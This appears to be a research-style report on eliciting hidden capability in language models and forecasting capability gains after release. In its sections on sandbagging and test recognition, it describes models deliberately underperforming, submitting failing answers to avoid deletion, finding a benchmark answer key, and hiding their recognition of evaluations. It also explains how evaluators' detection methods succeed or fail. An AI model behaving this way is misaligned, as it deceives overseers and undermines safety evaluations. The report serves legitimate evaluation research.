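Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to translate the English examples into the question's language before answering worked about as well as steering. The model scored 66.1% on the math test with translation and 65.9% with steering. Translation required about 324 extra generated tokens per question, so the steering vector's main advantage was that it used less compute.

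### Do examples lose value as baselines rise?

If a model can already do the task, extra examples add little. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared 8 examples with 250 to 400. With more examples, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 86.3% to 82.3%, partly because the model made more formatting errors. Accuracy on school mathematics and graduate-level science changed by less than a point. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples were largely ineffective on recent open models compared with just asking the question, and suggests that the reasoning in standard examples may be simpler than what the models produce unaided.

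The evidence conflicts on whether more examples help models trained to reason. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five such models with worked examples chosen to be relevant to each problem. All five did worse than with no examples, and accuracy fell further as the number of examples grew. By contrast, Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less reasoning.

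The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues found that picking the examples most similar to the question worsened results on reasoning tasks, probably because similar-looking problems can need different methods. They also didn't report scores without examples. Accuracy might fall with the first few examples and recover as more are added. In that case, both studies could be right, and 128 examples might still be no better than none.

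GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, gained more from extra examples on some tasks than on others. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 128 raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 85.7% on questions about detective stories and from 89.6% to 91.5% on number theory, but left geometry at about 76%. Reordering the same 16 geometry examples so that each led more smoothly to the next raised accuracy to 81.2%.

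Too many examples can also worsen performance, which the additive formula doesn't allow for. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the performance of Gemini 2.0 models levelled off at about 10 algebra examples and mostly declined beyond 50. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) attributes such losses to the length of the prompt and to examples that distract the model from the question. A many-shot prompt that helped an old version could therefore hurt a new one that can do the task without the examples, because they still lengthen the prompt.

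Examples remain useful when they contain something the model couldn't have learned in training. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models only solved examples to infer the new rule from. Without examples, the models scored about 20%, the share of problems where ordinary arithmetic also gave the right answer. GPT-5 hardly needs help with ordinary arithmetic, but under the changed rules it improved steadily up to about 32 examples.

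Whether an update removes the gain from examples depends on what the examples contain. This may be one reason why Rudyk and colleagues found that few-shot gains shrank on one pair of models and grew on others. A better model may need fewer examples to learn an invented arithmetic rule or one bank's way of sorting messages, but it will still need some.

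## How do evaluators find capability that ordinary prompting does not show?

Evaluators look for hidden capability by testing the same model with progressively stronger elicitation, from a plain prompt to further training, and comparing the scores. When researchers hid a capability on purpose in experiments, training the model on a few correct answers usually recovered it, while prompting was unreliable. Telling whether a model is deliberately underperforming is much harder. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so their test scores may not reflect what they would do in use.

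### A search in steps

Under AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments, researchers run a pilot study, fix serious failures in the set-up, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. Someone evaluating a new version could work through these steps in the order below. The example uses invented scores from a test of finding security flaws in software, on which the old version scored 30% with a plain prompt and 45% with the best prompt anyone had written for it.

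| What the new version gets | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40% |
| Old version's best prompt, unchanged | 42% |
| The same prompt, stripped down | 47% |
| Prompt re-tuned for the new version | 55% |
| Re-tuned prompt, tools and more time | 70% |
| All of this after fine-tuning | 76% |

Evaluators run the pilot first because it catches problems unrelated to capability. If the marking program rejects correct answers, or the model refuses a fifth of the requests, all later scores will be too low. Reading a few dozen transcripts usually reveals such problems.

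The gain from the frozen prompt has fallen from 15 points to 2, and the new version's baseline is 10 points higher. From these results alone, an evaluator might conclude that the new version had absorbed most of the old gain. With 400 tasks, 7% of which change outcome, the remaining 2 points could easily be noise.

Removing parts of the prompt can show that it still contains something useful. Suppose it describes an unusual file format, which raises the score by 7 points, and prescribes a procedure for inspecting code, which now lowers it by 5. The two effects nearly cancel, and deleting the procedure raises the score to 47%. A prompt with ten instructions has 1,024 subsets, so evaluators would normally remove one instruction at a time, but this can miss redundancy. If two instructions both tell the model to check its work, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both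 would lower the score.

The re-tuned prompt adds another 8 points, which brings the total gain from prompting back to 15 points, the same as on the old version. The old prompt had become less effective, but the model still responds to prompting as much as before.

Tools and extra time add 15 points, but it's less clear how much of that gain reflects the model's own capability. A program that searches code for known flaws, for example, may supply an ability that the model lacks. This hardly matters for judging risk, because people who misuse the model can run the same program. But to find out whether the new version is better at using tools, the evaluator has to give both versions the same tools.

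Extra time often means more attempts. If a model solves each task with probability p per attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves every task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts. But an average of 30% can also mean that the model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts would then raise the score only to about 50%. Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is easy for a working exploit but much harder for a proposed chemical synthesis.

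How much each step appears to add depends on the order of the steps. If tools had come before re-tuning, they might have raised the score from 47% to 68%, leaving only 2 points for the re-tuned prompt to add. The table is therefore better read as a record of one search than as a measurement of each technique's value.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on examples of the task done well. It changes the weights, so it isn't an intervention in the sense used here, but it can show capability that the interventions missed. If a few examples raise the score a lot, the model could probably do the task already, but if the same gain takes thousands, the training may have taught it something new.

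### A capability that a shorter answer seemed to reveal

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that asking for brief answers brought out large amounts of hidden capability. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard tests and picked out 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then tested seven models on those problems with a prompt that limited answer length. The average score of the four larger models rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the average for the three small models fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

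Llama 3.1 405B reportedly rose from 41.5% to 67.2%. The starting figure may be a mistake, because the paper also gives 41.5% as the average for all large models, while its appendix gives that average as 49.5%.

The way Hakim chose the problems exaggerates the gain. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems with each of two prompts. If half of the failures with each prompt are due only to its wording, switching to the second prompt will let the model solve 10 of the 20 problems it missed with the first. Someone who tested only those 20 would see the score rise from 0% to 50%, although the switch also makes the model fail 10 problems it had solved before.

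Hakim used 115 problems that large models tended to get wrong with the ordinary prompt. The models always picked the most likely next token, so rerunning the ordinary prompt as a control should mostly reproduce the same errors. He also chose the larger models partly because they showed the effect strongly, and he calls his estimate of how much brevity closed the gap an upper bound.

If this were the whole explanation, the small models' scores should have fallen a lot, because the same selection favored problems they had happened to get right. Their scores fell only 3 points. But the brief prompt may have helped every model for a reason unrelated to brevity.

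On the three multiple-choice tests, which supplied 68 of the 115 problems, the ordinary prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:". The brief prompt asked for the letter of the answer and one sentence of explanation. The marking program counted a response as wrong if it found no letter, so a model that explained the right answer in prose might get no credit.

The scores fit this explanation. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the small models led by 71.4 points, so the larger models scored at most 28.6%. It is hard to believe that they knew so little elementary science. Upasani and colleagues used a harder version of this test, and format also seemed to explain Llama 3.3 70B's low score there when the prompt contained no examples. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, was the only test where Hakim's ordinary prompt already specified the form of the answer.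 Asking for brevity did not narrow the gap on BoolQ, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly. An error rate of 1.5% across all 46,035 responses would mean about 690 errors, and choosing problems that large models failed would tend to concentrate those errors in the chosen set.

The math problems are better evidence for brevity because neither prompt specified an answer format. The small models led by 13.1 points with the ordinary prompt and trailed by 7.7 with the brief one. But there were only 13 math problems, so a 7.7-point lead is one problem on average.

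Hakim doesn't report how the brief prompt did on the other 1,370 problems. If it made no difference there, the larger models' gain over the whole set would be about 2 points, and a loss of 2.2 points on those problems would cancel it. Testing all the problems with a prompt that asked for a letter but set no length limit would show how much of the gain came from brevity. The study does show that a single plain prompt can badly understate a model's capability.

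### What people can extract and what deployment can trigger

An evaluator may want to know how much capability people could draw out of a model with effort. The evaluation team then stands in for likely misusers, so the result depends on whether the team is at least as good at elicitation as they are. AISI compares potential misusers by technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford.

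Suppose 20 specialists spend two months trying to get a model to help with an attack. If the likely attackers are individuals with less skill and time, the team's best score is a reasonable estimate of the most those attackers could achieve, but people around the world could find more over several years. A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat the search when better techniques appear and restrict access if the results are worrying, but it can't withdraw weights that are already public.

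Ordinary use might also trigger a capability that the model didn't show in the test, even when nobody is looking for it. For example, a model might do badly on a test question about writing malware but write it competently in the middle of a long programming job. Evaluators can't rule this out by being more skilled than the attackers, because the low test score may come from the model itself. For instance, the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

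The evaluator then has to argue that elicitation removed whatever made the model underperform. Fine-tuning does this only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalizes it for doing so, and the penalty changes how it behaves on the test tasks.

Each part of this argument can fail. If the model holds back on only one of ten tasks, and five are used for training and five for testing, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, where training may never affect it. Training may also fail to penalize underperformance if the people who wrote the examples are worse at the task than the model, because the model can match their answers while still holding back. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it can only reward good answers that the model produces.

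### Capabilities hidden on purpose

To test whether elicitation works, researchers need a model that they know has the capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

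Fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers, such as programming and math. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models performed better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, however many examples were used. This is a particular problem after an update, because the previous version is a convenient source of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, and say their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such tests.

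Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers, recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did much worse on math when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

Capabilities locked this way may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, because the lock works like a simple switch and the researchers had just trained the models to do the tasks well. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the total was still small.

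### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning requires correct answers, which evaluators may not have for a dangerous task. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) instead added small random numbers to a model's weights. This normally makes a model perform worse. But if the model is performing below its ability, the noise may disrupt whatever is holding it back before it damages the underlying skill, and so raise the score.

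They tested each model at about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. For models that were trying to answer correctly, φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. For models that were underperforming, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. A simple classifier using φ told the two groups apart with 96.2% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

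Most of the underperforming models had simply been told to give wrong answers, which makes the multiple-choice results hard to interpret. Suppose a model that follows this instruction scores 10% on questions with four options. If noise stops it from following the instruction and it starts guessing, it will score 25%, so φ will be 2.5 even though the model has recovered no real skill. φ would still correctly show that something was wrong with the original score, but m would be a poor estimate of what the model can do.

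Math results are more convincing because guessing rarely gives the right number. In the most realistic experiment, Mistral Large read developers' notes during a task saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. It solved only 20 of 30 school math problems, although nobody had told it to underperform. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the notes. A model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries, so picking the best of several hundred copies can't explain the perfect scores.

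Evaluators can use the method without correct examples, but they must be allowed to change the model's weights. Tice and colleagues suspect it may work less well on harder tasks such as software engineering, where noise could destroy the skill before it disrupts the underperformance.

### A blind test of detection

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were underperforming, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the evaluators did not. A red team from AISI and its partners made five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two had been trained to score at least 10 percentage points lower on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to mislead the evaluators.

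The evaluators, called the blue team, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly classified all three normal ones as underperforming. Calling every model normal would have given them three correct answers.

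The red team had trained the underperforming models to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model. This worked better than training them on the outputs of a model told to do badly, probably because the errors looked natural. The probes correctly flagged one of these models, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team couldn't tell which warnings to trust.

The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers per test. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But the team still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes improved the normal models too. A jump in the score after fine-tuning shows that the earlier test missed something, but not that the model was hiding it.

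Evaluators who only want to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging. If training on one correct answer raises the score from 40% to 70%, they should treat the model as capable of 70%, whatever the reason for the earlier score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now to remove possible sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging matters more when someone has to decide whether to trust the model or the company that trained it.

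The training has to use tasks on which the model is underperforming. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on tests where it already performed normally did not restore its performance on the others. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. An evaluator who has correct answers only for harmless tasks may therefore learn little about the model's capability on dangerous ones.

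The exercise had too few models and only one blue team, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that decides to underperform on its own may be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal that it is underperforming, or harder, because it might also resist attempts to elicit the capability.

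### Models that recognize a test

A model can underperform without a password if it can tell that it's being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set.

A model can also score higher because it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that a difficult web-research question came from a benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

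Models can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to O'Brien, AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who relied on the model's own remarks would have wrongly concluded that recognition had become rarer.

Evaluators may learn more by looking inside the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs that the model recognized it was being tested on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. This suggests that the model represents tests and real conversations differently, but the figures don't measure how much this changes its behavior.

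Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring that change directly. If P_T is the rate of some behavior in test-like settings and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use, the evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

In the worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer accepts up to 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in deployment, so it passes the test but would exceed the developer's limit in use.

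Only separate scores for test-like and ordinary settings can show whether a model behaves differently in the two. Over an equal mix of both settings, a model that does something every time in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones has the same average as a model that does it half the time in both, no matter how many results are averaged.

A proposed audit called TRACE begins with the exact claim a developer wants to make, such as "this model completes fewer than 10% of these attacks". The auditor builds a realistic version of each test task and checks whether people can tell it from the original. The model then does both versions. Where the results differ, the auditor removes possible cues one at a time, such as an unusually precise question or an artificial-looking file name, to find which ones affect the results. Finally, the auditor narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

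When a model recognizes that it is being tested, some claims based on the results are less reliable than others. If the model carried out an attack in the test, it can carry out that attack, at least under those conditions. A claim about how often it would do so in use is weaker, and a claim that it stays below a safe limit may be completely wrong. Recognition is therefore a bigger problem for reassuring results than for alarming ones.

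TRACE is still mostly a proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied it only to published accounts of earlier incidents and have not run new tests. Building the realistic versions will probably be the hardest part. Some dangerous tasks exist only as tests, and a model may detect differences that people miss. If an auditor can't build a convincing realistic version, then under TRACE the effect on the claim is undetermined. That is reasonable, but it leaves the developer without an estimate of the model's capability.

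### Steering against recognition

A more direct check is to change whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes too. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe such an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behavior, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. This is good evidence that recognizing the tests caused part of the model's good behavior in them.

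Someone with access to the activations could try the same thing with a steering vector. They would compute the vector from pairs of similar tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Subtracting the vector during a capability test should make the test seem more like ordinary use to the model.

The result means little unless the evaluator also checks that the vector reduced the model's recognition of tests. Suppose a model without steering identifies 80% of tests as tests and completes 10% of a set of dangerous tasks. The table shows four invented results for the same model with steering.

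| Tests identified | Tasks completed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | recognition was lowering the score |
| 20% | 10% | recognition had little effect on the score |
| 20% | 3% | the vector damaged the skill, which may hide any gain |
| 75% | 10% | the vector failed, so the check shows nothing |

The second and fourth rows have the same score on the dangerous tasks, so an evaluator who looked only at that score could mistake a failed vector for evidence that recognition didn't matter. The first column could also mislead, because the vector might stop the model from reporting that it is in a test without stopping it from recognizing the test. A separate probe for recognition would help rule this out. Random vectors of the same strength would show how much of the change came just from disturbing the model.

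This check works only as well as steering does on the newest model. A vector from the previous version may no longer work, and one rebuilt with the same method can fail too, as the French vector did on Gemma 2 9B. The model might also detect the vector or recover from it partway through an answer. If steering got weaker with each version, the check would produce less and less evidence that recognition mattered, even if the real effect of recognition were growing.

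A developer could also test the vector on a planted capability by training a copy of the new version to underperform whenever it recognizes a test, then checking whether the vector restores the copy's score. If it doesn't, a reassuring result from the same vector on the new version itself deserves little weight.

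## Can the gains still to come be forecast before deployment?

Researchers can forecast only some of these gains before deployment. They can estimate how much a known technique will help a stronger model by testing it on weaker ones, but they can't do this for a technique that nobody has invented yet. Users may have several new techniques within a year of a model's release.

Suppose a model scores 50% at release with the best method its evaluators could find, and 62% a year later with a better one. The weights are the same, so the later gain of 12 points comes from the better method. Evaluators deciding whether the model was safe to release could only have guessed at that gain.

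### Predicting a known technique from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, asked whether results from weak models could predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help strong ones. Researchers usually plot scores against training compute within one model family, but most families have only three to five sizes. Combining families gives more data, but the same compute produces more capability in some families than in others.

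They therefore replaced compute with a measure based on benchmark scores. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that accounted for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three accounted for about 97%, so three numbers, s₁, s₂ and s₃, were enough to describe a model's capability.

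In most of their experiments, the curve they fitted to the scores on a new task was

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α))

The forecast is based on two S-shaped curves, which start near 0, rise and level off near 100%. One was fitted to scores without the technique and the other to scores with it. The predicted gain is the distance between them.

An invented example shows why this is better than extrapolating the gains themselves. Capability is a single number c, and the log-odds of success are −4 + c without the technique and −4 + 1.5c with it.

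| Capability c | Without | With | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 3 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38 |
| 8 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 2 |

A straight line fitted to the gains of only the three weakest models would predict a gain of nearly 60 points at c = 8. The two curves correctly predict that the gain grows and then almost disappears as the baseline nears 100%.

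Ruan and colleagues tested their forecasts on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that they left out of the capability measure. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The predictions were accurate with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and more accurate than predictions based on model size or compute. As capability rose, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew much more than the extra gain from voting over five answers.

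They also published predictions in May 2024 for models that did not exist yet. By September they had checked these predictions on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves held up well for several tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable. This is stronger evidence than a test on existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the results.

With this method, a well-chosen set of 12 models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so someone proposing a new prompting technique could make a rough forecast without testing dozens of models.

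However, the forecast depends on new models resembling the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic text, began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting at a lower level of compute than other families, but their gain then grew more slowly. The math experiment also used only pretrained models, so its fitted curves can't be used to predict when a developer will train a model to reason without being asked, or how much that training will reduce the gain from prompting.

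### Fine-tuning as an early sign

Some abilities are harder to forecast because weak models score no better than chance on them. Scores start to rise only once models pass some threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate that threshold from models that had not reached it.

They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss L, which is lower the better the model predicts text. They described the score on a task as

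score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score of a model that can't do the task, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises after that. Fine-tuning a model on the task moved E towards weaker models, and more training examples moved it further. If D is the number of examples, the threshold followed

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

for constants k, a and C. To forecast when prompting alone would work, they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted this formula, and then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

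With invented constants k = 0.05, a = 1 and C = 1.70, the threshold is a loss of 1.79 with six examples in a prompt, 2.00 after fine-tuning on 400 examples, and 2.14 after fine-tuning on 6,400. A model with a loss of 2.1 would fail the task when prompted but show some ability after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples. Its developer could then expect prompting to start working in a later model with a loss of about 1.79.

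Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved at different points in training, and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. To see how early the method worked, they left out the more advanced versions. It could then make forecasts for models trained with up to about four times as much compute as the most advanced version still included on two of the tests, and about twice as much on the others. Even within that range, one forecast for GSM8K failed although a forecast from weaker models had succeeded.

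A forecast that extends only to four times the current compute may not reach far enough for a developer whose next model will use ten times as much. Snell and colleagues contrast this range with that of OpenAI's forecasts, which covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute but were for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

They also tried a harder programming test, APPS, where even Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that models trained in the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). There is no Llama 2 model of that size to test the prediction.

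These are forecasts about the next model. For later gains from a model already released, the more relevant finding is that fine-tuning brought out abilities in weak models that prompting brought out only in stronger ones. If the weak models already had those abilities, a better prompt might someday bring them out too, and the fine-tuned score would be an early sign of that gain. Snell and colleagues leave open whether the models had the abilities before fine-tuning.

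### What better scaffolding adds

Scaffolding is a likely source of later gains because companies keep improving it after a model's release. If the scaffolding in commercial programming tools brought out much more capability than the kind evaluators use, published test results would already be too low.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, checked this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions and several more rate them. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

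Anthropic and OpenAI designed Claude Code and Codex for their own models and give them much longer prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to estimate how much chance could affect the comparison. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

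METR checked several possible reasons for the lack of improvement. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. METR also corrected scores where the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It looked for these errors on tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own, so the check could hardly have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage.

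The comparison slightly favored METR's scaffolds, because METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own, ReAct or Triframe, seemed to work better with the same model. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best scaffold may change between models, as the best prompt does.

The transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds were poorly suited to working without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway. A human programmer would probably have intervened, so the commercial scaffolds may still be better in everyday use. A comment in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that people generally find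 GPT models better in Codex, but it gives no measurements.

The result also doesn't rule out a moderate gain, because time horizons are hard to measure precisely. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Comparing both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but probably not all of it. METR also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might have used that scaffold better, although it doubts that this would more than double the time horizon.

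Still, this is a small example of the kind of re-test needed for forecasting. METR ran it about six months after GPT-5's release, with a newer version of Codex than in its earlier tests, and found no detectable gain. Its earlier trials of commercial scaffolds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either. These results don't show what a new kind of technique would add.

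### Is the overhang growing?

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied how to get more out of open models, argues that current models have a lot of untapped capability and that people consistently underestimate it. He thinks this untapped capability has grown in some ways, because companies put far more effort into building new models than into studying existing ones, and shrunk in others, because people find the easiest improvements first. He says an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brings very large gains.

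His main point is that to show a model is safe, evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than both today's engineers and those of the next two, five or ten years. When someone asked him what current models could do with better elicitation, he answered that we will know much more in three years, just as we now know more than we did three years ago. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test now. Researchers could instead test it on past models, by checking whether the best models from a year ago can match today's models when used with every technique now available.

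The overhang may have shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because developers now use reinforcement learning to reward models for solving large numbers of tasks, which should bring out most of the easily reached capability on similar tasks. Messier work, such as running a small business over several months, is harder to reward automatically, so models may still perform below their ability there. Evaluators could still set a rough upper limit by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messy work as on the tasks it trained on.

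That limit depends on comparing tasks that may not be comparable. Agents make more obvious mistakes when operating a computer through its screen than when writing code. This may be partly because developers have spent less effort eliciting the skill, but using a screen may also be harder for these models. The size of the remaining overhang depends on which explanation matters more.

Using more computing power when running a model is another possible source of gains. One rough guess is that spending very large amounts on each task could get current models to do what ordinary models will do 6 to 12 months later. Although current settings are already expensive and work well, someone could still find a better way to spend the money.

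One argument that the overhang will widen is that present elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently capable model, for example because it recognizes every test. If they fail gradually instead of all at once, the overhang should start to widen before anyone notices. This could happen even if the model isn't deliberately hiding its abilities, since evaluators might not know how to elicit them.

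This argument is a prediction, made without measurements showing that the decline has begun. It is also compatible with the other view. Reinforcement learning could have narrowed the gap for recent models even if elicitation fails on later ones, and the gap could shrink in programming while widening in other work.

Re-testing old models would provide some evidence. Evaluators could test each version on the same tasks at release and again a year later, using the best techniques available at the time, and compare how much the versions' scores improved. If the gains became smaller from one version to the next, on several scales and on tasks with room to improve, the overhang that people manage to find would be shrinking.

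That wouldn't be enough, because elicitation might miss the same capability on both dates. Evaluators would also need to plant a known capability in successive versions, hide it in the same way each time, and measure how much of it a fixed amount of effort recovers. If the share recovered fell from 95% to 60% as the models became more capable, that would be evidence that the gap is widening, at least for capabilities hidden in that way.

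### How much room to leave

Developers who can't forecast later gains can leave a margin for them by treating a model as more capable than its test results suggest. Under the July 2025 text of the EU's code of practice, developers should use state-of-the-art elicitation and also leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. The text doesn't set the size of that margin, so developers have to work it out themselves.

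The right margin depends on who can use the model and for how long. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that an open release would require a test team that stands in for the entire machine learning research community, which a developer can't assemble. It suggests forecasting improvements, and monitoring them by continuing to apply new elicitation methods to a fixed set-up that conservatively represents how people use the model.

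Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, show with a mathematical model how test results can fall behind. Let y be the true level of danger and x the highest level that the tests detect. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, the chance that they find nothing above x is

e^(−k(y − x))

and the result falls short of the truth by 1/k on average. On an invented scale from 0 to 100 with k = 0.2, the average shortfall is 5, and a fixed margin could cover it.

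Now suppose there are no working tests above level 50. A model whose true level is 60 is 10 levels into that gap, so the average shortfall is 15. At a true level of 80, it is 35. The shortfall now grows as fast as the danger does, so no fixed margin will be enough for long. The same would happen if elicitation stopped working above a certain level of capability. Bova and colleagues recommend investing both in tests near the current frontier and in tests for more severe dangers, but warn that measuring sensitivity accurately will usually be difficult.

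Evaluators sometimes judge future development as well. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating beyond human control. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk improvement of that kind. By METR's own assessment, then, its forecast held up once. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. The range of 75 to 350 minutes describes how uncertain the measurement was with the methods METR used, so it doesn't serve as a margin for later techniques.

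To base a margin on measured gains, developers would need a record of how much past models improved after release. Suppose evaluators re-tested five models after a year and found gains of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 points. A new model scores 35% on a dangerous task, and the developer's limit is 50%. Adding the average gain of about 10 points would put the model at about 45%, under the limit, but two of the five models gained more than the average. Adding the largest gain would put it at 55%, over the limit.

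A new model's later gain could exceed the largest gain on record. With five earlier models, if the new model's gain is equally likely to hold any rank among the six, it has a one in six chance of being the largest. With 19 earlier models, the chance would fall to one in 20. This calculation assumes that new models have no more undiscovered gains than old ones did. If the overhang is growing, the chance of exceeding the margin is higher, and a longer record won't correct for this unless the developer also accounts for the trend.
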